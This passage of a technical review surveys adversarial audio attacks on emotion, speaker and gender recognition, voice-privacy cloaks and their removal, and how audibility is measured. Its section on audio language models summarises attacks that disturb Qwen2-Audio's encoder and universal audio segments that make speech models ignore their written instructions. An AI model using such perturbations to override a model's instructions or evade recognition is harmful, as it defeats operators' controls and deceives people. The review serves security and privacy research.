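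The researchers turned altered spectrograms back into sound and report that a listener can usually pick out the altered version because it is noticeably quieter. This was an informal observation, not a listening test, but it matters because loudness is one of the cues people use to judge emotion. A quieter voice may sound sadder or calmer, which would partly justify the model's new answer. The accuracies of 1% to 2% are for the altered spectrograms, not for the sound rebuilt from them. They show how fragile the models are when an attacker controls their input directly, but not that a natural-sounding recording would have the same effect.

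### Pretrained networks

Mousavi and colleagues reported a much stronger test in October 2026. They altered the waveform itself, kept every perturbation at least 30 dB below the speech, and attacked classifiers built on three large pretrained networks. The pretrained networks stayed fixed, while a small classifier learned how to mix their layers for each task. The tasks included recognising four emotions from IEMOCAP, identifying speakers and recognising spoken keywords.

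Four attacks were run on every clip, each with 50 steps and two starting points. The first raised the classifier's loss, the second reduced the distance to the nearest decision boundary, the third moved z as far as possible, and the fourth shaped the perturbation according to human hearing. A clip counted towards the classifier's score only if its answer stayed correct under all four attacks.

| Pretrained network | Emotion | Speaker | Keyword |
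|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2 Large | 67.5% → 0.8% | 87.6% → 0.5% | 95.2% → 5.5% |
| HuBERT Large | 68.9% → 0.9% | 90.6% → 0.7% | 94.2% → 5.9% |
| WavLM Large | 71.2% → 1.3% | 94.3% → 0.8% | 96.1% → 7.5% |

The attacks changed more than 98% of the correct emotion labels, so large-scale pretraining by itself gives almost no protection. The speaker classifiers were far more accurate than the emotion classifiers before the attack but did no better under it. This answers the objection to earlier work that emotion models are easy to fool because they have low confidence even on clean speech.

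The table overstates how well any single attack works, because an attacker needs only one of the four to succeed on each clip. The attacker also has complete knowledge of the pretrained network, the mixture of layers and the classifier. The pretrained networks are public, but the mixture and classifier in a commercial product usually are not.

### Changing only some of the samples

The saliency attack on spectrograms produces a sparse perturbation, meaning that it changes only selected values. In audio, attackers want sparse perturbations partly because fewer changes might be harder to hear. If an attacker changes one sample in 16 by the full ε instead of changing all of them, the perturbation has a sixteenth of the power, which is 12 dB less. However, an isolated change to one sample is a tiny click that spreads over all frequencies, so a sparse perturbation isn't necessarily less noticeable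 than a smooth one with the same power.

STAA-Net is a generator network for sparse attacks on emotion recognition. Chang and colleagues state the goal as

minimise ‖δ‖₀ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and ‖δ‖∞ < ε

where ‖δ‖₀ is the number of samples that change. An exact search is out of the question, because a clip of 96,000 samples has an astronomical number of possible combinations of places to change. STAA-Net therefore splits each change into a size and a yes-or-no choice:

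δᵢ = vᵢ · mᵢ

Here vᵢ lies between −ε and ε, and mᵢ is 1 if sample i changes and 0 otherwise. One part of the network condenses the recording, and two branches then produce v and m.

The yes-or-no choice causes trouble in training. The branch for m first produces a number rᵢ, and a threshold at 0.5 turns this into 0 or 1. A threshold has no useful gradient, so the network would not learn where to place the changes. Chang and colleagues solve this by applying the threshold at random only about half the time during training. Otherwise the network uses rᵢ itself, which lets the gradient through. The complete loss is

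L = L_adv + λ₁‖v‖₂ + λ₂‖m‖₁ + λ₃‖r − m‖₂

L_adv is the untargeted Carlini–Wagner loss. The other terms keep the changes small and few, and pull each rᵢ towards 0 or 1 so that the network behaves in use as it did in training. The λs set the terms' relative weights.

Chang and colleagues trained the generator against one of two emotion models and then tried the results on four. Emo18 and Zhao19 are small networks with about a million parameters each, while wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM have about 90 million. For comparison, the researchers adapted projected gradient descent so that it, too, changed only a limited number of samples. The attack success rates on the DEMoS test set were as follows, with an asterisk where the attacker knew the model:

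| Model used to build the attack | Method | Emo18 | Zhao19 | wav2vec 2.0 | WavLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emo18 | STAA-Net | 78.5%* | 53.6% | 41.3% | 28.4% |
| Emo18 | Gradient descent | 67.8%* | 52.7% | 27.7% | 12.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | STAA-Net | 78.1% | 82.4% | 76.1%* | 52.1% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Gradient descent | 74.2% | 65.1% | 99.1%* | 33.6% |

STAA-Net's main advantages are speed and transfer. Once trained, it takes 0.01 seconds per clip, compared with 0.6 to 1.2 seconds for gradient descent and 8 to 80 seconds for two sparse attacks adapted from images. One of those sparse attacks, which changes a single sample, almost never worked. Gradient descent was clearly better when the attacker knew wav2vec 2.0, but its perturbations transferred less well to WavLM, probably because of the same overfitting as in speaker recognition. Ren, Han and colleagues had earlier trained a generator mainly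 to transfer between emotion models (*Enhancing Transferability of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Lifelong Learning*, 2020).

Which substitute model worked better depended on the dataset. On DEMoS, attacks built on wav2vec 2.0 transferred to WavLM nearly twice as often as those built on Emo18. On IEMOCAP, attacks built on Emo18 transferred more often, at 51% compared with 46% for wav2vec 2.0.

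Sparsity also had a mixed effect on transfer. When Chang and colleagues removed the term that limits how many samples the generator changes, it changed all of them. Transfer to WavLM fell from 28% to 8% for the generator trained on Emo18, but rose from 52% to 73% for the one trained on wav2vec 2.0.

In another variant, trained against Emo18 without the term for the size of the changes, the generator collapsed and produced perturbations of zero. The paper still reports success rates of 13% on both small models, about 2% on wav2vec 2.0 and just under 2% on WavLM, and does not explain them. A perturbation of zero can't change a label, so part of the reported success, at least on the small models, may have another cause.

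The generator trained on Emo18 changed an average of 6.25% of audio samples on the test set and 12.5% on the validation set, which are exactly one and two samples in 16. This suggests that the network changed samples in a repeating pattern rather than at the best places in each recording.

The researchers also didn't play the clips to anyone. Their signal-to-noise ratio, about 17 dB, compares only the peaks, so it can't measure sparsity.

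Sun, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, choose the places to change with a saliency map instead of a second output branch. A saliency map gives each part of the input a number for its influence on the model's answer. In the simplest kind, this is the size of the gradient. The attack keeps the most influential places as a mask m and confines its changes to them. Combined with an ordinary gradient step, such an attack looks like this:

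δ ← clip(δ + α · m · sign(∇J), −ε, ε)

where the mask multiplies each entry separately. SIGMA computes the mask once and can reuse it with other models and other sparse attacks, which saves time. Sun and colleagues tested it on IEMOCAP and TESS, a set of recordings by two actresses. They describe its success rates as competitive with other sparse attacks under the same limits. They also report a trade-off between the strength of the attack and "explanation consistency", roughly how well the saliency map holds up when the input changes.

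SIGMA alters features from a pretrained network, not the waveform, so an attacker would still have to turn the altered features back into sound. This makes it more useful for studying where emotion models are weak than as a practical attack.

A saliency map also shows only which parts of the input influence the model's prediction. In *Beyond Saliency*, Nasr, Ren and Johnson (2025) object that the usual maps for emotion recognition highlight regions of a spectrogram without showing whether these are real acoustic markers of emotion. Changing a highlighted region may alter what people hear if the region is a loud, high-pitched syllable. But the region could also be faint background noise, in which case the model has been relying on something that no listener would use.

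### Audio language models

An audio language model takes both sound and text as input and outputs text, so a user can ask it how a speaker feels. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection* (2025) lists emotion and gender recognition among the abilities of these models. Researchers have attacked them in several ways, but very little of this work concerns emotion. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published attack that uses a nearly inaudible perturbation to change the emotion such a model reports.

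The closest method is in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025). An audio language model has an encoder, F, that turns sound into a series of vectors for the language model to process. The attack leaves the language model aside and looks for a perturbation that moves these vectors as far as possible:

maximise ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

This takes much less compute than calculating gradients through the whole system. The attack targeted Qwen2-Audio, an open model, and was meant to stop it from recognising spoken commands.

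The language model gets the tone of voice from the same vectors as the words, so the attack might well disturb its emotion recognition too. But moving the vectors in an arbitrary direction could just as easily produce nonsense or a refusal to answer. An attacker would need a more specific objective to turn "angry" into "sad" while the model still reports the words correctly.

*Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) presents audio segments that silence a model or make it ignore its written instructions, with success rates above 95%. Some work only if the speaker has a certain attribute, such as a particular gender or language. The attack thus uses the model's sensitivity to the speaker's gender, but it does not make the model mistake one gender for another. *Exploring Audio Editing Features as User-Centric Privacy Defenses* (2025) examines whether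 speakers can use ordinary audio edits, which can be plainly audible, to stop language models from inferring their emotions.

Measuring an attack's success would also be harder than with a classifier. If a model describes a speaker as "tense" in one answer and "frustrated" in the next, the recognised emotion may have changed, or only the wording. The model may also infer emotion from the speaker's words. If someone says "I'm furious" in a flat voice, the model may answer "angry" because of the sentence, and a perturbation that affects only the tone might not change the answer.

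### When people disagree about the emotion

The labels of an ordinary classifier have a similar problem. At least three annotators labelled each utterance in IEMOCAP, choosing from nine emotions. Gao and colleagues kept only the label that a majority had chosen. Chang and colleagues used four classes and merged excitement with happiness, which left 5,531 of the 10,039 utterances and excluded all the frustrated speech.

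Such choices affect what counts as a successful attack. If a perturbation changes the recognised emotion from "neutral" to "happy", Chang and colleagues count an error, but Latif and colleagues do not, because they put neutral and happy speech together in the positive class. Facchinetti and colleagues removed anger from all three of their collections, so their results do not cover the emotion that a call centre would probably care about most.

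Leaving emotions out of a model's labels also tends to make attacks look harder than they would be in practice. Frustration lies between anger and sadness in many people's judgement, so a model with labels for all three would probably have a boundary close to many angry clips. If frustration is not a label, the attacker has to push those clips to sadness or another distant label.

An ordinary attack success rate counts every change from the majority label to another emotion equally, even when annotators disagreed about the clip. For example, if two annotators label a speaker angry and a third labels her frustrated, an attack that changes the model's output from "angry" to "frustrated" counts as much as one that changes it to "sad", a label no annotator chose.

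One way to separate them is to compare the model's probabilities with the annotators' votes. Let pᵢ be the share of annotators who chose emotion i and qᵢ the probability that the model gives it. The disagreement is

D = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. The invented figures below are for the same speaker:

| | Angry | Frustrated | Sad | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
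| Annotators | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | |
| Model, original clip | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Model, altered to "frustrated" | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Model, altered to "sad" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The shares are rough with only three annotators, but the measure does distinguish a change that some people would accept from one that nobody would. A stricter measure would count an attack as successful only if no annotator chose the new label. Both would give lower figures than the usual count, and the difference would be largest on clips where people disagree most.

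The fall from 71% to 1.3% on WavLM leaves little doubt that a small perturbation can change a model's prediction, whether or not the labels are right. The labels do matter for the stronger claim that the new prediction is wrong about the speaker's emotion.

Recordings of real conversations would be a further test of both claims. Facchinetti and colleagues note that acted collections are less noisy and less realistic than natural speech. Actors usually portray one emotion at a time, and clearly enough for others to name it. Everyday emotion is often weaker and more mixed, so models probably classify it by smaller margins and can be fooled with smaller perturbations. But annotators would also disagree more often about the correct label, so fewer of the changed labels would be clearly wrong.

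The most direct check is to have people name the emotion in the original and altered versions of a clip, without knowing which is which, and to compare their answers for the two versions rather than compare them with the dataset's label. Gong and Poellabauer asked listeners to name the emotion, but only for five altered clips. Latif and colleagues had 200 altered clips but asked only whether people could tell them from the originals.

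## Changing or hiding the recognised gender, and voice privacy

The correct gender label is less often in dispute than the correct emotion, but a classifier with only two labels is bound to be wrong about anybody whom neither describes. (Some researchers call the labels "sex", because they stand for a biological difference.)

### Pitch and resonance

Men's vocal folds are on average longer and thicker than women's. In ordinary speech they vibrate about 120 times a second, compared with about 200 for women's, which makes the pitch lower. Men also have longer vocal tracts, and this lowers the resonances of their vowels. A vocal tract of length L behaves roughly like a tube closed at one end, with resonances at

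Fₖ = (2k − 1) · c / 4L

where c is the speed of sound, about 350 metres a second in warm, moist air. A tract of 17.5 cm resonates near 500, 1,500 and 2,500 Hz, and one of 15 cm near 583, 1,750 and 2,917 Hz, which is 17% higher. The tongue and lips move the resonances with every vowel, but the difference between long and short tracts remains.

A classifier can tell a speaker's sex from the resonances of the voice alone. In *Hiding Speaker's Sex in Speech Using Zero-Evidence Speaker Representation*, Noé, Miao and colleagues (2022) changed only the pitch of recordings from 69 speakers. Their classifier's equal error rate, which is its error rate when it mistakes men for women as often as women for men, rose only from 3.7% to 6.3%. When they trained the classifier on pitch-shifted speech, the rate was 4.4%.

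Disguising a voice audibly therefore requires changing both cues. An adversarial perturbation can leave both almost unchanged, as it can with the cues to emotion. But an accurate gender classifier places most voices far from the boundary between the labels. A clearly male voice has no similar label close to it, whereas an angry clip may be close to "frustrated".

Few researchers seem to have tested adversarial attacks on gender classifiers, so it is hard to say how well these classifiers resist them. The main published test of a small waveform perturbation still appears to be Gong and Poellabauer's 2017 attack, which raised one network's gender error rate from 12% to 31%. A modern attack would probably raise the error rate much further. Mousavi and colleagues' perturbations defeated even very accurate keyword classifiers, so high accuracy on clean speech offers little protection. Impersonation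 attacks on speaker recognition also work across genders, though they sometimes need more queries. But neither experiment tested gender recognition, so the effect on current gender classifiers is a guess.

### A wrong answer or no evidence

Most later work on gender has a different aim, which is to leave the classifier with nothing to go on. By Bayes' rule, an observer who receives a recording x should update their belief about the speaker like this:

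P(woman | x) / P(man | x) = [P(woman) / P(man)] × [P(x | woman) / P(x | man)]

The logarithm of the last factor is the log-likelihood ratio. If it is zero, the factor is 1 and the recording doesn't change the observer's estimate. For example, an observer who thought there was a 70% chance that the speaker was a woman before hearing the recording still thinks so afterwards. Noé and colleagues call this "zero evidence".

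An attack that makes the gender classifier wrong every time still leaves strong evidence of the speaker's gender. The log-likelihood ratio is far from zero but has the wrong sign, so anyone who discovers this can recover the true gender by reversing every answer. The ideal error rate is therefore 50% for a speaker who wants to conceal their gender, compared with 100% for an attacker who wants the wrong label.

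Concealment systems also differ audibly from adversarial examples. They usually rebuild the speech, which makes the voice sound different, often on purpose.

### Taking gender out of a voice

Gender is easier to remove from a speaker embedding than from sound. In *Adversarial Disentanglement of Speaker Representation for Attribute-Driven Privacy Preservation*, Noé, Mohammadamini and colleagues (2020) trained an encoder to compress embeddings in a way that made the speaker's gender hard for a second network to predict. A decoder then rebuilt the embedding with the gender value set to 0.5, halfway between the two labels. A classifier gave a randomly chosen woman a higher "female" score than a randomly chosen man 99% of the time before this treatment and 55% of the time afterwards, where chance is 50%. The equal error rate for speaker verification rose slightly, from 1.7% to 2.4%.

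That classifier was trained on ordinary embeddings, and the researchers warned that one trained on treated embeddings might still detect the gender. The method also failed on newer embeddings. Chouchane, Kerenciler and colleagues (2023) built a similar system for ECAPA-TDNN in *Differentially Private Adversarial Auto-Encoder to Protect Gender in Voice Biometrics*, but the gender classifier still scored 98%. They then added random noise to the compressed embedding. More noise hides gender better but makes verification less accurate.

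*Generating gender-ambiguous voices for privacy-preserving speech recognition* (Stoidis and Cavallaro, 2022) presents GenGAN, a system that alters the sound itself. It trains two networks against each other. The discriminator learns to give real spectrograms their true gender labels, 0 or 1, and generated ones a label near 0.5. The generator learns to produce spectrograms that conceal the speaker's gender but stay close to the original, and another network turns them into sound. Gender recognition accuracy fell from 91% to 54%, close to guessing, but a transcription system's word accuracy also fell, from 96% to 77%. Converting spectrograms back into sound accounts for only about 2 points of the loss in word accuracy.

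The zero-evidence method of Noé and colleagues preserves the words much better. It splits speech into pitch, content and a speaker embedding of 192 numbers, and another network can recombine all three into a waveform. An invertible network transforms the embedding so that its first number is the log-likelihood ratio for gender. The system sets this number to zero, reverses the transformation, and adjusts the pitch so that its mean and spread are halfway between those of men and women. In principle the speaker's other characteristics survive, because the other 191 transformed numbers stay the same.

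The gender classifier's equal error rate rose from 3.7% to 29%, or 24% when the researchers trained the classifier on protected speech. Nineteen listeners rated the voices from 1 (male) to 5 (female), and the average ratings were close to the neutral 3. Different speakers also remained fairly distinct. A verifier comparing protected recordings had equal error rates of 13% for women and 10% for men, up from 8% and 1%. When the researchers gave every speaker the same average embedding instead, these rates were about 40%.

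An error rate of 24% is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the sound still carried evidence of gender even when the ratio in the embedding was zero. One possible reason is that the method assumes the content part carries no trace of gender.

A newer system, RASO, comes from Qu, Panariello and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-free Adversarial Sex Obfuscation in Speech*. It moves the average pitch towards a neutral value, initially 150 Hz, and modifies the lower 40 of 80 mel bands, which contain the resonances that differ most between men and women. It also trains against a fixed gender classifier to make its output as uncertain as possible. If p is the classifier's probability for "male", the uncertainty is the entropy

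H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

which is highest at p = 0.5. (The loss printed in the paper has the wrong sign and would make the classifier more certain, but this is probably a misprint.)

| Method | Gender error, classifier unaware of the method | Gender error, classifier retrained on altered speech | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenGAN | 9% → 46% | not tested | 4.4% → 23.4% |
| Zero evidence, original test | 3.7% → 29.0% | 24.1% | 4.0% → 4.8% |
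| Zero evidence, retested by Qu and colleagues | 7.2% → 36.9% | 16.4% | 1.8% → 2.5% |
| RASO | 7.2% → 55.4% | 47.3% | 1.8% → 2.5% |

Qu and colleagues tested RASO on the same classifier they had trained it to confuse, so the 55.4% result does not come from a fair test. The 47.3% result against a retrained classifier is more convincing, though the test had only 40 speakers and nobody listened to the resulting audio.

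### Cloaking one's own voice

Many people who want privacy would still like to sound like themselves. They want a friend to recognise them in a voice message without a company that scans messages for voiceprints being able to identify them. An evasion attack on their own recordings could achieve this.

Deng, Teng and colleagues (2022), in *V-Cloak*, trained a generator network for this purpose. It keeps every sample within ε of the original and minimises

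L_speaker + α · L_words + β · L_masking + γ · ‖δ‖₂

L_speaker is the similarity between the speaker embeddings before and after the perturbation is added. L_words measures how much the output of a transcription network changes, and L_masking measures how far the perturbation exceeds the level that the speech would mask for a listener. L_words was essential, because without it transcription systems made more errors than there were words.

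Deng and colleagues tested V-Cloak on five speaker-recognition systems, including a commercial one from iFlytek. On average, 94% of the altered recordings no longer matched their speaker, and the equal error rate was 46%. The word error rate rose only from 6.2% to 7.7%, and processing took about a hundredth of the recording's duration. But the perturbation was loud, with about 14% of the speech's power (a signal-to-noise ratio of 8.4 dB). At the lowest setting, the ratio was 15.5 dB and 88% of recordings still failed to match.

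Even when a perturbation hides Alice's original voice, an observer can still tell that her recordings belong to one person if they all end up with similar false voice features. The observer can also run known recordings of Alice through the same software and compare the results with an anonymous clip. Against this attack, V-Cloak's average equal error rate fell to 27%. To counter it, Deng and colleagues moved the recordings towards a target voice that the observer doesn't know, which brought the rate back up to 43%, or 36% if the observer discovers the target.

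Using a real person's voice as the target makes strangers' recordings match that person. In *Any-to-any Speaker Attribute Perturbation for Asynchronous Voice Anonymization*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) instead train their generator to push the altered recordings in each batch towards the mean of their own embeddings. Without this step, the equal error rate was 71% when a verifier compared altered recordings with originals, but only 22% when it compared altered recordings with each other. With it, the rates were 47% and 39%. The drop from 71% to 47% does not reduce privacy, because 50% is the ideal here too.

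Both methods hid speakers much less well from a stronger recogniser that was not used to train the generators. On ECAPA-TDNN, which was used to train them, the equal error rate was 37% with V-Cloak and 47% with the new method. On the stronger recogniser, the rates were 2.5% and 7%. These were higher than its 0.6% on unaltered speech, but it still recognised most of the speakers the methods were meant to hide.

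Rounding the samples to a coarser scale also cut the rates on ECAPA-TDNN, to 4% for V-Cloak and 8% for the new method. Deng and colleagues had found that rounding made little difference. A difference in the perturbation's loudness may explain the disagreement. At ε = 0.1, the original V-Cloak could change a 16-bit sample by up to 3,277 steps, far more than the error from rounding to multiples of 256. Chen and colleagues retrained V-Cloak without the word term and put four times as much weight on keeping the perturbation small, so their perturbation was probably quieter.

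Systems that hide emotion mostly change the sound audibly. *Emotionless* converts speech to neutral speech, which lowered speaker-recognition accuracy by only about 0.12%, so a voice assistant could still tell who was talking. *Exploring Audio Editing Features as User-Centric Privacy Defenses* considers changes to tempo and pitch. Perturbations fool emotion classifiers easily, so a fainter cloak that lets friends hear the speaker's real mood should be possible. It would probably have the same trouble with unfamiliar models as the cloaks for identity.

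### Removing the cloak

Someone else may be able to remove a perturbation that a speaker has added. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations*, using LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, with perturbations 31 to 33 dB below the speech.

The researchers distinguish three levels of knowledge about how the speaker made the perturbation. An ignorant remover has none and relies on general treatments, such as compression or added noise. A semi-informed remover has access to the method and can train a network on pairs of original and altered recordings. For the well-informed case, they trained the generator and the remover together, so that each adapted to the other.

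The table shows results for male speakers, whose unaltered recordings had an equal error rate of 1.2%. A higher signal-to-noise ratio means the altered recording is closer to the original. The iterative momentum attack produces one of the perturbations, and a generator network produces the other.

| Remover | Perturbation | Treatment | Signal-to-noise ratio | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
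| Ignorant | momentum attack | added noise | 31.2 → 23.9 dB | 56.7% → 13.0% |
| Ignorant | generator | rounding | 32.4 → 27.0 dB | 18.6% → 3.9% |
| Semi-informed | momentum attack | trained network | 31.2 → 35.1 dB | 56.7% → 30.7% |
| Semi-informed | generator | trained network | 32.4 → 42.6 dB | 18.6% → 1.2% |
| Well-informed | generator | jointly trained network | 32.4 → 50.3 dB | 18.6% → 1.2% |

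Chen and colleagues conclude that an ignorant remover cannot eliminate the perturbation, a semi-informed one removes part of it, and a well-informed one nearly restores the original. This is true of the waveform, but error rates are more relevant to privacy because an observer can identify a speaker without restoring the original sound. Adding noise took the recording further from the original but still exposed many speakers. Against the momentum attack, it exposed more speakers than the trained network did, although the network produced a closer copy of the original.

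The well-informed remover is less of a threat than it seems, because it works only if the speaker uses the generator it was trained with. An earlier conference paper on the idea, *On the Generation and Removal of Speaker Adversarial Perturbation for Voice-Privacy Protection* (2024), presents removal as a useful feature that could let speakers restore their own recordings and investigators unmask criminals. But anyone who obtained a copy of the remover could unmask everyone who had used that generator.

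Another experiment in the removability study is closer to what an outsider could do. The researchers trained a generator on its own, used it to alter a set of recordings, and then trained a remover on pairs of original and altered recordings, which anyone with a copy of the cloaking software can make. The remover improved the signal-to-noise ratio only from 33.2 to 36.4 dB, so much of the perturbation remained. Yet the equal error rate for male speakers fell from 24.0% to 1.5%, almost as low as for unaltered speech.

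### Privacy that has to last

A speaker has to choose a perturbation that works against today's models, but an observer can store the published recording and wait for better recognisers or better tools for removing the perturbation. Unlike an impersonator, who needs to fool one system once, the speaker needs the perturbation to defeat every system that anyone tries on the recording for as long as the speaker's identity matters.

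Voice anonymisation can lose effectiveness quickly as attackers improve. In *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation*, Panariello, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested an anonymiser that replaces the speaker's voice with another, a more drastic change than a perturbation. The equal error rate, where a lower figure means weaker protection, fell from 30% against the standard attacker from the 2024 VoicePrivacy Challenge, a research competition, to 14% against the 2026 attacker.

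Both attackers take known recordings of possible speakers, run them through the same anonymiser, and compare the results with the anonymous clip. Panariello and colleagues therefore protect the known recordings, such as a person's public posts. If hₜ is the anonymiser's internal description of moment t, they look for a perturbation that maximises

(1/T) Σₜ ‖hₜ(x + δ) − hₜ(x)‖₁

where T is the number of moments. When an attacker puts such a post through the anonymiser, the result is largely unintelligible and useless for comparison. With perturbations 34 dB below the speech, the equal error rate against the 2026 attacker rose from 14% to 45%. The method can even help with clips that people anonymised and released years ago, because it leaves those clips alone.

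The perturbation protects only recordings that the speaker controls, so it can't protect an old voicemail that somebody else has. One purification method, which uses a network trained on perturbed speech, also removed nearly all of the benefit for perturbations at 34 dB and quieter. Panariello and colleagues argue that the perturbation still makes identification more expensive, which may discourage a company from scanning millions of posts, but it offers little protection to a whistleblower whom somebody is determined to identify. If a recording must stay anonymous for ten years, it would be safer to release a transcript or have a synthetic voice read one, although the choice of words can still identify the speaker.

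## Keeping the altered voice natural

Researchers call their altered recordings "inaudible", "natural" or "indistinguishable", often as if these words meant the same thing. They cover at least four claims:

- Nobody can hear the change.
- The clip sounds like natural speech.
- People hear the same speaker in the same mood.
- Nobody suspects tampering.

By definition, an adversarial example has to leave the speaker and mood as people heard them before. A good voice clone fails this test because it sounds natural but is the wrong person. If an attacker adds traffic noise to a voice message, people can hear the change, but the voice may still sound natural, with the same speaker and mood. A faint metallic buzz might leave the speaker and mood clear and still make a listener suspicious. How much it matters that the voice sounds natural and the change goes unheard depends on who is listening.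 An attacker who uploads a file to an automatic service may have no human audience, while one who plays a clip in an office does.

### What the decibels measure

The 31.5 dB that Chen and colleagues report for FAKEBOB is a ratio of powers, so the perturbation has 0.071% of the speech's power. Its amplitude is a larger fraction of the speech's, about 2.7%, because amplitude scales with the square root of power.

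For STAA-Net, the sparse attack on emotion models, Chang and colleagues compare only the highest points of the two signals:

SNR = 20 log₁₀(max x / max δ)

Their figure of about 17.5 dB means the perturbation's peak is 13% of the speech's peak. Comparing this with FAKEBOB's figure requires knowing how much of the time each signal is near its peak. Suppose the speech has an average (root-mean-square) amplitude of one-eighth of its peak. If the perturbation moves every sample by the full 13%, it has slightly more power than the speech, and the power ratio is −0.6 dB. If it moves only one sample in 16 by that amount, the power ratio is 11.5 dB. The peak formula gives 17.5 dB in both cases.

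Chang and colleagues treat noise as imperceptible when the ratio is close to 20 dB, citing an earlier paper. No single limit of this kind can be right, because the ratio is either averaged over the whole clip or taken at one moment in it. If someone speaks at 65 dB, a steady noise 30 dB below the speech is still at 35 dB in the pauses, where a listener with headphones can probably hear it.

Many researchers also report PESQ, a program that compares two recordings using a model of human hearing and gives a score of up to about 4.5. Its developers designed it for telephone networks and codecs. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022) uses both PESQ and the signal-to-noise ratio, but warns that nobody knows how closely these measures match human hearing.

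Duan and colleagues tested several measures of quality in their work on parrot training. They made 30 clips with added noise, 30 with added everyday sounds, and 30 with changes to the pitch or tempo. Thirty students compared each clip with its original on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with their ratings. A correlation of 0 means the measure is useless. The ideal is 1, except for the two norms, where it is −1 because a larger change should get a lower rating.

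| Measure | Noise | Everyday sounds | Pitch or tempo | All clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.25 | 0.23 | −0.10 | 0.04 |
| L∞ norm | −0.67 | −0.54 | 0.07 | −0.41 |
| L2 norm | −0.77 | 0.09 | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| NISQA, a neural quality model | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Model fitted to listeners' ratings | 0.92–0.94 for noise and pitch or tempo | 0.96 | see left | 0.93 |

The signal-to-noise ratio was almost no help in predicting the ratings across the whole set. The low figure for noise alone is odd, because Duan and colleagues also report that ratings rose steadily as the noise became quieter. The fitted model matched the ratings best, but that is partly to be expected because the researchers had trained it on ratings of the same kinds of clips.

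Listeners rated how similar the speakers in the two clips sounded, from 1 (very different) to 7 (very similar). Duan and colleagues call the result "perceptual quality", but the question was about the speaker. Somebody talking beside a stream is still recognisably the same person, so added sounds could score well however loud they were.

*On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) describes small perturbations that shift the scores of a neural network trained to rate speech quality. A high score from such a network is therefore weak evidence that a clip sounds natural if the attacker used the same network to build it.

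### Hiding under louder sounds

A loud sound can make a quieter one at a nearby frequency inaudible, an effect called masking. *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbations for Targeted Attack in Speaker Recognition* (Wang, Guo and Xie, 2020) uses masking to shape perturbations against an x-vector system. The method calculates how loud the perturbation may be at each frequency in each short frame of the recording.

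It begins by finding the sounds that can hide others. These are peaks in the spectrum that are loud enough to hear. Where two peaks lie within half a Bark of each other, only the louder one counts. (The Bark scale divides frequencies roughly as the ear does.) A peak at frequency j, with level P(j) in decibels, hides sounds at frequency i up to the level

T(j, i) = P(j) − 6.025 − 0.275 b(j) + S(j, i)

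where b(j) is the peak's position in Barks and S lowers the limit as the two frequencies move apart. The method then combines the effects of all the peaks with A(i), the quietest level that people can hear in silence:

T(i) = 10 log₁₀(10^(A(i)/10) + Σⱼ 10^(T(j, i)/10))

For example, 1,000 Hz lies at about 8.5 Barks. A 70 dB peak there hides sounds of up to about 62 dB at the same frequency, so the perturbation can be strong where the speech is strong. In a pause, only A(i) remains, so the perturbation has to be almost silent.

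The attack adds a penalty for every frequency at which the perturbation's level, P_δ, exceeds the limit:

minimise J(x + δ, t) + α · average over i of max(P_δ(i) − T(i), 0)

Wang and colleagues first ran an ordinary attack with a bound on the change to each sample, then removed the bound and continued with this penalty. The ordinary attack made the system recognise the chosen speaker 71% to 74% of the time, depending on the speakers' genders. After the masking stage, the success rate was 94% to 98.5%. The increase may not be due to masking, because the later stage also had 1,000 extra steps and no bound.

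The masked clips had perturbations with more energy than the unmasked ones, and slightly worse signal-to-noise ratios and PESQ scores. But the energy was in places where people noticed it less. When 30 people compared 20 pairs, they judged the masked clip closer to the original 69% of the time and the unmasked one 11% of the time, and had no preference the rest of the time.

This test shows that masking helps, but it doesn't show that the perturbations are inaudible, as the paper's title claims. Listeners would have to compare masked clips with unaltered ones to establish that. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) includes such a comparison for attacks on transcription. Its 25 listeners rated 82% of the original clips as clean, 36% of the masked ones and 14% of those from the basic attack.

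The shortfall may have occurred partly because the limit enters the calculation only as a penalty. Wang and colleagues reduced α whenever the attack failed, which let more of the perturbation rise above the limit. Their frames were also 128 milliseconds long. If a frame contains the end of a pause and the start of a loud vowel, the vowel raises the limit for the whole frame, and the perturbation may be audible in the pause.

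Some researchers deliberately relax the limit. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) tests tolerances of up to 40 dB above it. People may therefore hear the result even when a paper's method includes "psychoacoustic hiding". Nearly the same penalty remains in use in *E2E-VGuard* (2025), a tool for protecting voices from cloning.

### Keeping only the loud parts

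In January 2026, Park and Kim published a simpler method for evading speaker recognition. It divides the recording into short frames and frequency bands, measures the energy in each cell, and changes only cells with at least a hundredth of the 95th-percentile energy. It uses the same kind of masked gradient step as the saliency-based attacks on emotion models, but loudness determines the mask. The equations thus confine the perturbation to the louder cells, where the speech is more likely to hide it. The paper's conclusion instead describes a perturbation in low-energy regions, which is probably a slip.

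With the mask, the iterative attack had a PESQ score of 3.77 and a signal-to-noise ratio of 38 dB, compared with 2.61 and about 28 dB for the fast gradient sign method, at similar error rates. But the fast gradient sign method, which takes only one step, is a weak baseline. The same iterative attack without the mask had a PESQ score of 3.24 to 3.29, and the momentum attack, also without a mask, reached 3.69, so the masked attack scored less than 0.1 points above the best existing method.

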